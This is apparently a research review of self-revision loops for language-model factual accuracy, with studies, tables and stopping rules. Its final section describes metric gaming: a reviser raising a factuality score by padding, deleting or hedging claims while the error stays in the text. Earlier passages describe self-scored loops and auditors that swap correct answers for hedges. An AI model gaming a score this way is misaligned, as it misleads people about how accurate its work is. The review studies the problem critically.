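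Assuming that correction and error rates stay constant over several rounds is less safe than Yang and colleagues' curves suggest. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, revise its GSM8K answers five times. In the first round, it fixed 42.3% of the wrong answers and made 2.0% of the correct ones wrong. If those rates had held, accuracy would have risen from 74.0% to 94.3% after five rounds, but it reached 87.5%.

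They also ran a stress test in which the reviser got a corrupted copy of the problem. In one case, a charge for every 10 minutes became a charge for every 17, and the reviser changed a correct answer of 75 dollars to 40. The first-round rates predicted that accuracy would settle near 29%, but it fell from 70.0% to 11.6%. Ordinary revision does far less damage, but in both set-ups the prediction from the first round was too high.

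### Why later rounds fix less

Some errors are harder to find than others. The evaluator catches the easy ones early, and if it missed an error in the first round, it will probably miss it again. Suppose the good evaluator always catches four-fifths of errors and never catches the other fifth, and that the errors the reviser introduces divide in the same way. This changes the results of every round after the first.

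| Share correct after | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rates | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| A fifth of errors invisible | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.881 | 0.874 | 0.867 |

The second row peaks and then declines, which constant rates can't produce from these values. The reviser breaks 5% of the correct claims in each round, and the evaluator can't detect some of the resulting errors, so they accumulate.

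Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave research agents up to ten rounds of feedback from DeepVerifier, the evaluator that checks an answer through a few narrow questions. The loop stopped early if DeepVerifier accepted an answer. GAIA here is the full set of 165 tasks, which need web searches, file handling or reasoning. XBench-DeepSearch is a Chinese search benchmark, and BrowseComp questions require facts that are extremely hard to find. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

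| Test and agent's model | Start | After 2 rounds | Best | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2 | 56.5 | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| GAIA, GPT-4.1 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| XBench-DeepSearch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

With Claude, accuracy on GAIA peaked around the fourth round. Wan and colleagues also counted how many answers changed from wrong to correct, and from correct to wrong, in each round. Corrections outnumbered new errors at first but soon mostly stopped, while new errors continued.

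About 40% of answers were still wrong when accuracy peaked. More rounds probably couldn't have corrected many of them, because the loop never rechecked a wrong answer once DeepVerifier had accepted it.

The decline after the peak is weak evidence by itself. On 165 tasks, the fall from 60.1% to 58.9% is a difference of two answers. XBench-DeepSearch went from 47% to 41% and back to 45% in consecutive rounds, so much of the movement is noise. The round that scored best out of eleven would also tend to score lower on new tasks. The overall gain is more reliable. After ten rounds, 11 more answers were correct, 10 of them on the tasks that required web browsing.

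Extra rounds may be riskier for long reports than for GAIA's short answers, which are either right or wrong, because a revision of a long report can fix one claim and lose another. Mr Dre's agents were still losing a fifth or more of the criteria they had covered at the fourth turn, and in the DRACO study the third version of GPT-4.1's reports scored lower on facts than the second.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compared free-form answers with multiple choice. Accuracy in both formats generally levelled off after one or two rounds. Free-form answers improved faster at first, but with more revisions their meaning drifted and more of them became wrong. Multiple-choice answers, both right and wrong, stayed stable.

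*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) is a counterexample, in which models kept correcting answers to reasoning problems in later rounds and made few correct answers wrong. The method refines several answers in parallel and takes a majority vote, so an error introduced into one answer rarely changes the result. A long report has no single answer to vote on, although a program could in principle compare several revisions claim by claim.

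### Stopping when the evaluator accepts

The simplest rule is to stop when the evaluator finds nothing wrong. How far to trust its approval depends on how often it approves correct and wrong answers. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the relation, which is Bayes' rule written in odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}}\text{ after acceptance} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}}\text{ before} \times \frac{\text{share of correct answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}$$

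For example, DeepVerifier was tested on 90 web-browsing answers, of which 48 were correct and 42 wrong. It accepted 79% of the correct answers and 29% of the wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 2.8. Of the 50 answers it accepted, 38 were correct and 12 wrong. A loop that stopped once DeepVerifier accepted an answer would therefore leave errors in nearly one in four accepted answers.

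*Odds Law* also gives the expected number of attempts. If the evaluator accepts a share $q$ of all answers and there is no retry limit, a loop needs $1/q$ attempts on average. At DeepVerifier's acceptance rate of 50 in 90, that is 1.8 attempts. The calculation assumes that each attempt produces a fresh, independent answer. Revisions of one draft tend to repeat its errors, so hard tasks will take longer.

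Long texts cause the opposite problem. If a biography contains 30 claims, all correct, and the evaluator wrongly flags 8% of correct claims, as DeepFact-Eval did with GPT-5, the chance that it flags none of them is $0.92^{30}$, or about 8%, assuming the false alarms are independent. A loop that stops only when the evaluator flags nothing will therefore usually revise a text that has no errors. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would trigger an unnecessary revision about a quarter of the time.

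### Score thresholds, fixed budgets and keeping the best version

Wu and colleagues compared the main alternatives on the same saved revisions. The evaluator, the same small model, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct.

The paper's own rule, VRR-Stop, applies the limit $c/(b+c)$ to individual answers. It converts the votes into a probability that the current answer is correct and revises only while that probability is below the limit. No single confidence threshold would suit both the ordinary loop and the stress test. The limit was 95% in the ordinary loop, where almost any doubt justified a revision, and 29% in the stress test, where an answer had to be probably wrong before revision made sense.

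A more cautious rule, VRR-Guard, keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a revision wins at least five more votes. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Rule | Ordinary loop | Corrupted problem |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Always five rounds | 87.5 | 11.6 |
| Estimate whether revision helps (VRR-Stop) | 84.5 | 72.2 |
| Keep the best, with a margin (VRR-Guard) | 81.0 | 74.2 |

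A fixed budget of rounds gave the best results in the ordinary loop, where revision was safe, but results collapsed under it in the stress test. The two cautious rules avoided that collapse but produced a smaller gain in the ordinary loop. VRR-Stop's lead over no revision in the stress test is small enough to be due to chance.

Requiring more votes to accept an answer lowered accuracy in the stress test, from 69.0% when the loop stopped at five votes out of eight to 56.2% when it required seven. A stricter threshold rejects more wrong answers, but it also sends more correct ones to the reviser, and this reviser spoiled most of what it received. With a careful reviser, the stricter threshold could easily be the better choice.

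Which version the loop returns also matters. Returning the last version approved by a majority of votes gave 50.4%, while returning the version with the most votes gave 69.6%.

VRR-Stop needs an evaluator that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and up to 300 labelled pairs of answers before and after revision to estimate the rates. Llama 3 8B failed the first requirement because it accepted correct answers only three percentage points more often than wrong ones. VRR-Stop's estimates were so inaccurate that accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. With VRR-Guard, accuracy ended at 79.3% because random votes rarely produce a five-vote lead.

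For factual prose, keeping the best version means accepting a revision only if it raises the factuality score, as FACTCORRECTOR does. The increase needs to exceed a margin here too, because VeriScore often splits the same text into different claims on a second run, and a gain of one supported claim may come from the new split rather than from better accuracy. The rule also can't prevent damage that the score doesn't measure.

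Another option is to predict whether a draft needs revision before revising it. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of causal reasoning, the classifier blocked revision that would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang treats the results as exploratory because some classifiers may not have been tested on fresh examples.

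### Checking earlier than the final answer

All these rules apply to a finished draft. An evaluator can also check the material that goes into the draft, before an error spreads.

In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements while improving agent harnesses, the software that controls what a model retrieves, remembers and checks. Their program proposed changes to a harness, tried them on a few long tasks and kept those that helped. Three of the benchmarks test memory. AMA-Bench has questions about long records of an agent's actions, LoCoMo has questions about long conversations, and UltraHorizon requires an agent to discover the rules of an environment.

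The program tried several auditors that reviewed finished answers, and rejected the ones that reviewed every answer.

| Auditor | Answers changed | Improved | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Bench, every answer | 82 of 120 | 5 | 9 |
| AMA-Bench, only counting and state questions | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| LoCoMo, every answer | 22 | 2 | 6 |

Based on the published scores, the AMA-Bench auditor made about a quarter of the correct answers worse and fixed about 6% of the others. Only about 30% of the answers were fully correct to begin with, and the auditor could consult the original files, so neither a shortage of errors nor a lack of outside evidence explains its failure. On LoCoMo, three of the six losses came from replacing a correct answer with a hedge, such as a statement that the material couldn't confirm the answer.

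The more selective auditor did better. It had instructions to keep the draft unless the files contradicted it.

On AMA-Bench, the program kept a check that compares each note with its source as the agent writes it. This check flagged and repaired 17 of 18 notes during development. On LoCoMo, the program kept a check that runs when the agent combines evidence from several parts of a question. That check edited claims on only 4% to 5% of the test questions. Turning off the early checks lowered LoCoMo accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2% and the UltraHorizon score from 70.8 to 64.1.

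An early check is easier because it compares one note with one passage. It also prevents the same mistake from reaching several answers. For the Curie biography, an early check would compare the prize date with the Nobel website when the agent writes the date down.

The evidence against final checks is weaker than the evidence for early ones. The two auditors that checked everything made 15 answers worse and improved 7. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time. The auditors also ran on fairly weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In addition, a LoCoMo harness with two final auditors scored 82.2%, higher than the 80.3% scored by the harness that the program kept. Parashar and colleagues give more weight to the comparison of individual answers, because the score for a whole run also reflects other differences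 between the harnesses.

### What extra rounds cost

Each round costs about the same, but the gains shrink. For a report of 100 sentences, 80 of them correct, checking every sentence at DeepFact-Eval's price of $1.16 costs $116 per round. At the good loop's rates, the first round adds a net 7.2 correct sentences, at $16 each. Each additional correct sentence costs $41 in the second round and $106 in the third. Checking only the sentences that changed would make later rounds much cheaper, but it would miss any sentence made wrong by an edit elsewhere.

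More elaborate checks can use far more tokens. On Terminal-Bench, a set of software tasks, Parashar and colleagues had a model write tests designed to make the finished code fail. This improved results on two tasks but used 18 to 43 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

Stopping early saves money and preserves correct answers. Zhang's classifiers avoided a median of 56.5% of the revision tokens on BoolQ, but only 2% on the causal reasoning test. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to control how long to refine, and describes a related method, ConCISE, that cut the length of answers by about half. Confidence is a risky guide for facts, because a model can assign high confidence to a false claim, such as that Curie won her chemistry prize in 1910 rather than 1911.

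Feedback takes fewer tokens per text if it also improves later texts, as in Gallego's system of saved lessons. Self-critique typically doubles or triples the tokens used for every text, while a saved lesson adds only the tokens needed to read it.

Gallego tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a mixed series of 12 writing tasks. On the final task of each type, the model scored 0.78 with feedback and memory and 0.52 with neither, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The model with memory had accumulated eight files by then. As in his shorter test, the scores did not measure factual accuracy.

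For factual accuracy, the most useful lesson to save would probably be a research habit, such as taking prize dates from the body that awards the prizes. Applying a saved lesson to a new draft can't damage an existing draft, which removes the main danger of extra rounds. But a wrong lesson would affect every later text that used it, so the saved lessons need checking too.

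## What complete loops do to factual accuracy

The fix and break rates of separate components only roughly predict how a whole loop will perform. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) did one of the more detailed tests of a complete loop on factual prose. They ran their loop, FACTCORRECTOR, with four language models on three sets of long answers, compared it with four other revision methods, and had people inspect some of the corrections.

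### How FACTCORRECTOR works

The evaluator is FactReasoner, which calculates the probability that each claim is true from the passages that support or contradict it. The loop has five steps:

1. Measure the draft's factual precision. If it reaches a threshold set by the user, return the draft.
2. Split the draft into claims, make each one understandable alone, and retrieve three Google results for each.
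3. Label each claim true, false or unverified.
4. Give the reviser the false and unverified claims. For each false claim, add every connected passage and a note on whether the passage supports or contradicts it.
5. Measure the revision's precision. If it has risen, keep the revision and return to step 1. If it hasn't, stop and return the previous version.

For the Curie draft, the reviser would receive the claim about 1910 together with the web page that gives that year and the Nobel page that gives 1911. It would also receive the claim about ceremonies, marked for removal.

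The reviser's prompt instructs it not to use its own knowledge and to reflect any disagreement in the evidence. In one of the prompt's examples, a passage states that George has three siblings but names four, and the sample correction is that he has either three or four. The prompt also instructs the reviser not to copy the original answer, which probably makes it rewrite more than the errors require.

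### Gains on weak drafts

The main test used 200 answers from VELI5, a dataset that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of VELI5's answers are the most upvoted human replies, and the rest are deliberately false answers from Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024.

They compared FACTCORRECTOR with these methods:

- **CRITIC**, the loop by Gou and colleagues, in which the model writes its own search queries and revises its answer after each search.
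- **RAC**, which checks each claim against the pages retrieved for that claim and corrects the ones that fail.
- **An own-knowledge prompt**, which asks the model to correct the answer from memory.
- **A question-search prompt**, which gives the model search results for the question as a whole and a list of claims that might be unverified.

The table gives factual precision. Each column names the model that ran the correction and also FactReasoner, which scored the result.

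| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 4.0 Small | gpt-oss-120b | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 | |
| CRITIC | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
| RAC | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | +0.16 |
| Own knowledge | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.72 | +0.17 |
| Question search | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | +0.17 |
| FACTCORRECTOR | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | +0.21 |

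FACTCORRECTOR gained the most on average, but the own-knowledge prompt came within 0.02 of it or beat it with three of the four models. Unlike in the self-critique experiments, which had poor results, these models weren't correcting their own work. Half of VELI5's answers are deliberately false, so a competent model can improve on them by ignoring the draft and answering from memory. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that the models may have seen similar Reddit threads in training.

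The FACTCORRECTOR paper describes its method's lead over every other method as consistent and statistically significant. But across the three datasets and four models, the lead reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05 in only 25 of 48 comparisons. On VELI5, the lead over the own-knowledge prompt was significant only with gpt-oss.

FACTCORRECTOR's revisions were also longer than the drafts. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average precision gives a rough count of the supported claims per text before and after revision.

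| Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.6 → 18.4 | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5.6 → 14.0 | 2.4 → 1.1 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 5.9 → 9.3 | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.0 → 12.6 | 3.0 → 2.4 |

With Llama, Mixtral and Granite, the number of unsupported claims fell by more than half. With gpt-oss, most of the gain in precision came from added claims. If the revised text had stayed at eight claims, with 2.4 of them unsupported, its precision would have been 0.70 instead of 0.84.

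The second dataset consists of 183 biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. FACTCORRECTOR raised their average precision from 0.64 to 0.86, and the question-search prompt raised it to 0.84. RAC did about as well as both. Averaged over the four models, the relative gain in precision (the change divided by the mean of the scores before and after) was 0.385 for both RAC and the question-search prompt, and 0.39 for FACTCORRECTOR.

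Correcting from memory worked much less well here. The own-knowledge prompt still helped with Llama and Mixtral, but precision slipped from 0.72 to 0.71 with Granite and fell from 0.56 to 0.33 with gpt-oss. Gpt-oss expanded the biographies from 16 claims to 36. By the same rough count, supported claims rose from 9 to 12 and unsupported ones from 7 to 24. Some of those 24 could be true but too obscure to appear in three search results.

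Search results therefore seem to matter a lot for biographies. Checking each claim separately and weighing the evidence in a probabilistic model adds much less, at least in precision.

### Little or no gain on strong drafts

The third dataset contains Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 200 questions from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum with strict standards for answers. These drafts were better to begin with.

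| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 4.0 Small | gpt-oss-120b | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.69 | |
| CRITIC | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| RAC | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | +0.02 |
| Own knowledge | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| Question search | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| FACTCORRECTOR | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | +0.01 |

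Three of the five methods made the drafts worse on average, as the fix and break rates would predict for drafts this strong.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' tables show that RAC gained precision on this dataset with Llama and gpt-oss, although they write that every method except their own, FACTCORRECTOR, lost precision. RAC's average change was slightly better than FACTCORRECTOR's, but only because of the gpt-oss results. FACTCORRECTOR was steadier, with no loss larger than 0.02.

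Even that small loss is puzzling, because step 5 of the loop rejects any revision that scores lower than the draft. Either this experiment used a single pass, which the method also allows, or FactReasoner scored the same text differently when it ran again.

FACTCORRECTOR also needs a lot of compute because FactReasoner makes many comparisons. To avoid this, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a Granite model with 5 billion parameters on VELI5's corrections, so that it could correct an answer in one call. The model's relative gain on VELI5 averaged 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the full loop. Its gain on the biographies was only 0.02, and precision fell on AskHistorians. The small model apparently learned to correct answers like those in VELI5, but little of what it learned carried over to other texts.

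### How often the methods changed true claims

Precision doesn't measure how many true statements a method altered during revision. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this directly with 100 short claims from the database Wikidata, all assumed to be true. Each claim came with one passage that supported it and one that contained misinformation. The correct response was to leave the claim unchanged. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no part in the revisions, judged whether each resulting claim still meant the same thing as the original.

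| Method | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 4.0 Small | gpt-oss-120b | Granite 4.0 Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRITIC | 41% | 31% | 20% | 9% | 77% |
| RAC | 87% | 77% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| Own knowledge | 30% | 17% | 17% | 37% | 40% |
| Question search | 10% | 6% | 13% | 19% | 29% |
| FACTCORRECTOR | 87% | 60% | 78% | 66% | 97% |

Averaged over the five models, RAC left 82% of the true claims intact and FACTCORRECTOR 78%. The question-search prompt left only 15% intact. Its precision on the biographies had almost matched FACTCORRECTOR's, so precision alone would not have shown this difference.

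A changed claim may still be true, because FACTCORRECTOR's prompt encourages answers such as "either three or four" and the judge had instructions to reject any change of meaning. Such an answer would still give the reader a vague statement in place of a definite true one.

The test is also unusually hard on FactReasoner. If it gives the supporting passage and the false passage equally strong links to the claim, the probability is exactly one half, and the program labels the claim unverified and prompts the reviser to remove it. Otherwise, even a small difference between the two links decides the verdict. In ordinary text, most true claims wouldn't be contradicted by a prepared false passage of equal weight.

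### What people found in the corrections

Human annotators examined FACTCORRECTOR's corrections of 30 VELI5 answers. Each original answer contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. For each of these claims, they compared the evidence with the correction.

| Wrong claims | Share | Correct claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Still wrong or not fully corrected | 26.4% | Partially preserved | 9.2% |
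| Changed more than necessary | 3.3% | Not preserved | 27.7% |
| Invalid | 2.9% | Invalid | 2.3% |

At these rates, FACTCORRECTOR corrected about 1.6 wrong claims in the average answer and failed to preserve about 1.2 correct ones, a narrow net gain. If partially preserved claims also count as losses, the losses slightly exceed the corrections.

"Not preserved" could mean that the revision dropped a correct claim or contradicted it, and the published labels don't separate the two. The difference is large, so the next table shows both extremes, counting partially preserved claims as correct and leaving out the few claims that the annotators labelled invalid or overcorrected.

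| | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 4.4 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Revision, if it dropped every claim that it didn't preserve | 4.6 | 0.6 | 88% |
| Revision, if it made all of them false | 4.6 | 1.8 | 72% |

Most of the missing claims were probably dropped. In one example from the dataset, the question is what a rainbow would look like if sunlight were polarised. The original answer wrongly states that no rainbow would form, but it also explains that polarised light oscillates in only one direction. The correction gets the main point right and is much longer, yet it leaves out that explanation. A reviser told not to copy the draft will lose sentences like that one.

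Under the earlier formula for repeated rounds, a fix rate of 67.4% and a break rate of 27.7% balance when 71% of the claims are correct. If a draft starts above that level, a revision at these rates would leave fewer of its original claims both correct and still present. The AskHistorians drafts were well above 71% by most of the scores, but the rates come from 30 VELI5 answers and may not apply to those drafts.

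The annotators judged only claims that came from the original answers. With Mixtral, the revised VELI5 answers contained nearly twice as many claims as the originals, so the annotators never checked a large part of the new text. They also compared the corrections with the passages the program had retrieved, so a misleading passage could have misled them too.

### Scoring a loop with its own evaluator

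FactReasoner both guided and scored FACTCORRECTOR's revisions, using the same language model and search engine each time. This weakens all the results except those from the Wikidata test and the human study.

Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 80 of them true. The evaluator flags 16 of the 20 false claims and, by mistake, 8 of the true ones, so it scores the draft at 0.76. The reviser then changes all 24 flagged claims into statements that the evaluator accepts, and the score rises to 1.00. If the 16 false claims became true but the 8 true ones became false, 88 claims are now true, so accuracy has risen by 8 points while the score has risen by 24. The text still contains the 4 false claims that the evaluator missed, and the score counts them as correct.

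A second evaluator would have made different mistakes, so it could have caught some of the damage. The first row of the VELI5 table shows how much evaluators differ. FactReasoner gave the same 200 drafts a precision of 0.78 when it ran on Llama and 0.62 when it ran on gpt-oss. That difference of 0.16 is three-quarters the size of FACTCORRECTOR's average gain.

The scoring doesn't explain all of the gains, because answers from the own-knowledge prompt scored 0.17 higher than the drafts without any feedback from FactReasoner. FACTCORRECTOR scored a further 0.04 higher, but that lead could easily come from using FactReasoner for both feedback and scoring.

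The reference corrections in the VELI5 benchmark are FACTCORRECTOR's output, so a new method judged by its similarity to them will score higher if it reproduces FACTCORRECTOR's mistakes and omissions.

Some loops still showed gains when the scoring was more independent of the feedback. People judged RARR's revisions, and in Marin's test GPT-5.5 graded answers that a separate program had flagged. The scores in the DRACO study were less independent.

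### Summaries revised to answer the evaluator's questions

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a loop for summaries of long documents. Its evaluator uses questions to measure two things.

To measure coverage, a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the main points of the document and tries to answer them from the summary alone. The coverage score is the share of questions it can answer. To measure factual consistency, the model writes 4 to 10 questions and answers based on the summary. It then answers the same questions from the document and compares the two sets of answers by the words they share. Answers that don't match well enough count as zero.

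The feedback is about as specific as it can be, listing questions that can't be answered from the summary, or wrong answers alongside the correct ones from the document. If a summary of a biography of Marie Curie gave 1910 as the year of her chemistry prize, the reviser would receive the question "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" and the answer "1911".

The table gives the average scores for all summaries, before and after revision. Linkbricks-V6-32B, an open model, ran the scoring.

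| Documents | Coverage | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.88 |
| CNN news | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Daily Mail news | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| Medical papers from PubMed | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.73 |

Coverage rose everywhere. Consistency fell for the arXiv papers and rose less than coverage elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a model adds material from a very long paper, it brings in passages that are only loosely relevant. They recommend correcting the facts before adding content, although their own loop adds content first.

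The rise in coverage is hard to interpret because the reviser receives a list of the questions the text failed, and the evaluator should ask nearly the same questions after the revision. Nguyen and colleagues set the evaluator to give almost the same output whenever it receives the same input, and the document doesn't change between rounds. Coverage may therefore rise just because the reviser addressed the listed questions. The questions also don't cover everything, since human assessors thought that only 60% of the question sets included all the key points.

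Nguyen and colleagues highlight relative gains of up to 84% in coverage and 47% in consistency for the patent summaries with the lowest initial scores. For all patent summaries, the gains were 40% and 7%. Selecting summaries with low scores exaggerates the effect of revision, because some of them scored low by chance and would have scored higher on a different set of questions even without revision.

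This study also used human raters, but they assessed the questions and answers, not the revised summaries. Of the answers with any content, 99% agreed with the source document. The consistency score was a less reliable guide to whole summaries. On one set of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, its Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.31, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. A rise of a few hundredths in such a score is weak evidence that a reader would find the summary more accurate.

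### Loops that also train the writer

Revisions can serve as training data, which extends the evaluator's influence to every later draft. Tran, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LEAF*, built a fact-checker for medical answers and used it in two ways. The first is a refinement loop: the fact-check results guide a new search, and the model answers again using what the search finds. The second trains the model on answers that the fact-checker has labelled, so nobody has to label them by hand. The models include Llama 3 8B and 70B, according to the preprint, *LEAF* (2024).

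Tran and colleagues report an 83% improvement in factuality scores at a healthcare organisation with its own private documents. If that is a relative gain in a score with a maximum of 100, the system must have started below 55, because a higher starting score would have ended above 100. It may have started so low because a general model had never seen the organisation's documents. Giving it those documents could by itself account for much of the gain.

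FenCE, the evaluator by Xie and colleagues, produces training data in a similar way. A model writes several answers to a question, and FenCE comments on each one. The answers are then revised using the comments, and FenCE scores the revised versions. The model trains on pairs of answers to prefer the ones with high scores. The revisions are meant to avoid little-known facts, since training a model to state facts it doesn't know could teach it to invent others.

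A wrong verdict from the evaluator does more harm in training than in an ordinary refinement loop. Rejecting a true claim during refinement affects only one text, but the same mistake in training can make the model less likely to state that fact, or others like it, in any text.

### Acceptance by a reviewer

Some studies of loops report how many outputs the evaluator finally accepted. *CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) used 402 student essays in which people had already marked the claims, the premises and the links between them. A creator model added detail, such as the type of argument and the standard of proof it should meet. A reviewer model then listed problems, and the creator tried again, for up to five rounds. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro.

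The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the essays in their first version and had accepted 91.3% by the end. Baba and Chudziak take this as evidence that the feedback loop is essential.

Repetition alone could produce nearly the same figure. If every attempt had a 34.6% chance of acceptance and the feedback did nothing at all, the share accepted within five attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.346)^5 \approx 0.88$$

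With blind retries, the accepted essays would have needed 2.2 attempts on average, compared with the actual 2.35. The feedback may still have helped. Some essays are harder than others, and the creator ran on a setting that makes its output repetitive, so blind retries would probably have achieved an acceptance rate below 88%. But we can't tell from the acceptance rate whether the creator learned from the feedback or just kept trying until the reviewer said yes.

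Baba and Chudziak compared the accepted results with the original human annotations. The results included 99.1% of the links that people had marked, but only 67.1% of the links in the results were in the annotations, and the rest were additions. Some of these additions were sensible, such as an argument connecting two premises to a conclusion that the annotators had left isolated. There is no such comparison for the first versions, so we can't tell whether the reviewer's feedback made the links more or less accurate.

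The best evidence that the feedback helped is a small manual check in which Baba and Chudziak compared the first and last versions of 10 revised essays and preferred the last version each time. They also found that the reviewer was sometimes too strict, objecting to reasonable choices. None of this concerns factual accuracy, but a fact-checking loop that reports only how many texts finally passed has the same problem.

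### When professional fact-checkers judge the result

Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, showed a loop's output to professional fact-checkers. Their system, QRAFT, receives a claim, a verdict on it and the evidence, and writes an article that explains the verdict to the public.

One GPT-4o-mini agent collects notes from the evidence and plans an outline, and another writes the draft. A GPT-4o editor agent then asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and turns the answers into a list of edits. The writer applies the edits, and the review repeats up to five times.

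Sahnan and colleagues measured factual precision on 1,227 claims with FActScore, using articles by human fact-checkers as the source of truth. A single prompt to GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74. QRAFT scored 0.81 before the editor's review and 0.83 after it, so most of its lead over the single prompt came from the planning stage. The review improved the citations more, cutting the share of links that weren't in the evidence from 3.5% to 1.3%.

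These scores are more credible than FACTCORRECTOR's because the editor didn't produce them. But an article can agree with an expert's on every fact and still explain the case badly, so an automated judge, Prometheus 2, rated the articles on a five-point scale. Professional fact-checkers did the same for articles on 12 claims about climate change, without knowing which system or person had written each article. Storm is another system that writes long articles in stages.

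| Quality and judge | GPT-4o-mini alone | Storm | QRAFT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, automated | 4.31 | 4.65 | 4.70 | |
| Relevance, fact-checkers | 4.41 | 3.75 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Clarity, automated | 4.33 | 4.11 | 4.77 | |
| Clarity, fact-checkers | 3.91 | 3.50 | 4.16 | 4.66 |
| Use of evidence, automated | 4.11 | 4.32 | 4.56 | |
| Use of evidence, fact-checkers | 3.62 | 3.29 | 3.45 | 4.79 |
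| Fit to publish, fact-checkers | 3.16 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 4.83 |

The automated judge rated QRAFT well above the single prompt on use of evidence, but the fact-checkers rated it slightly below. They also rated Storm below the single prompt on relevance, while the automated judge rated it above. The fact-checkers' articles covered only twelve claims, which are too few to settle such small differences, and the automated judge's scores came from different claims. The gap between every system and the human articles is much larger, especially on whether an article was fit to publish.

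The fact-checkers thought that QRAFT often had the right facts but didn't use them to settle the question. In an article about the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural, QRAFT reported how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels but didn't connect this to the claim. The fact-checkers also found that QRAFT sometimes presented a statement as generally true when the source had made it about a particular context. A checker that compares one claim at a time with a source could easily miss both kinds of mistake.

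They said a full QRAFT draft wouldn't save them much time, because they would have to check every argument against the sources. They were more interested in a version they could direct at each stage, from the outline onwards.

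## How a text can raise its factuality score without becoming more accurate

A factuality score depends on which claims a text contains and on whether they are true. A reviser can therefore raise the score by adding, dropping or rewording claims while leaving the error in place. This is a form of overfitting to the evaluator, and it can happen even when the evaluator judges every claim correctly.

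### Four revisions of the Curie draft

The table scores the Curie draft and four possible revisions of it with $K = 5$.

| Revision | Supported claims | Precision | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Repair: correct the year, delete the claim about ceremonies | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Deletion: remove both faulty claims | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Padding: keep both and add five trivial truths | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
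| Hedging: "She may have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910" | 3 of 4, if the evaluator skips the hedged claim | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The five trivial truths could be that Curie was a person, was once alive, had parents, had a name and became famous. The padded text still gives the wrong year, but it gets the same F1 score as the repaired text. The repaired text has precision 1 and recall 0.8, the padded text has precision 0.8 and recall 1, and F1 weights precision and recall equally.

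Hedging the wrong year leaves the error in the text and raises the score only with some evaluators. VeriScore, for example, extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, so a checker of that type might skip a sentence containing "may have". An evaluator that checks the year despite the hedge would leave the score at 0.60.

A different $K$ doesn't solve the problem:

| Revision | F1@3 | F1@4 | F1@5 | F1@10 |
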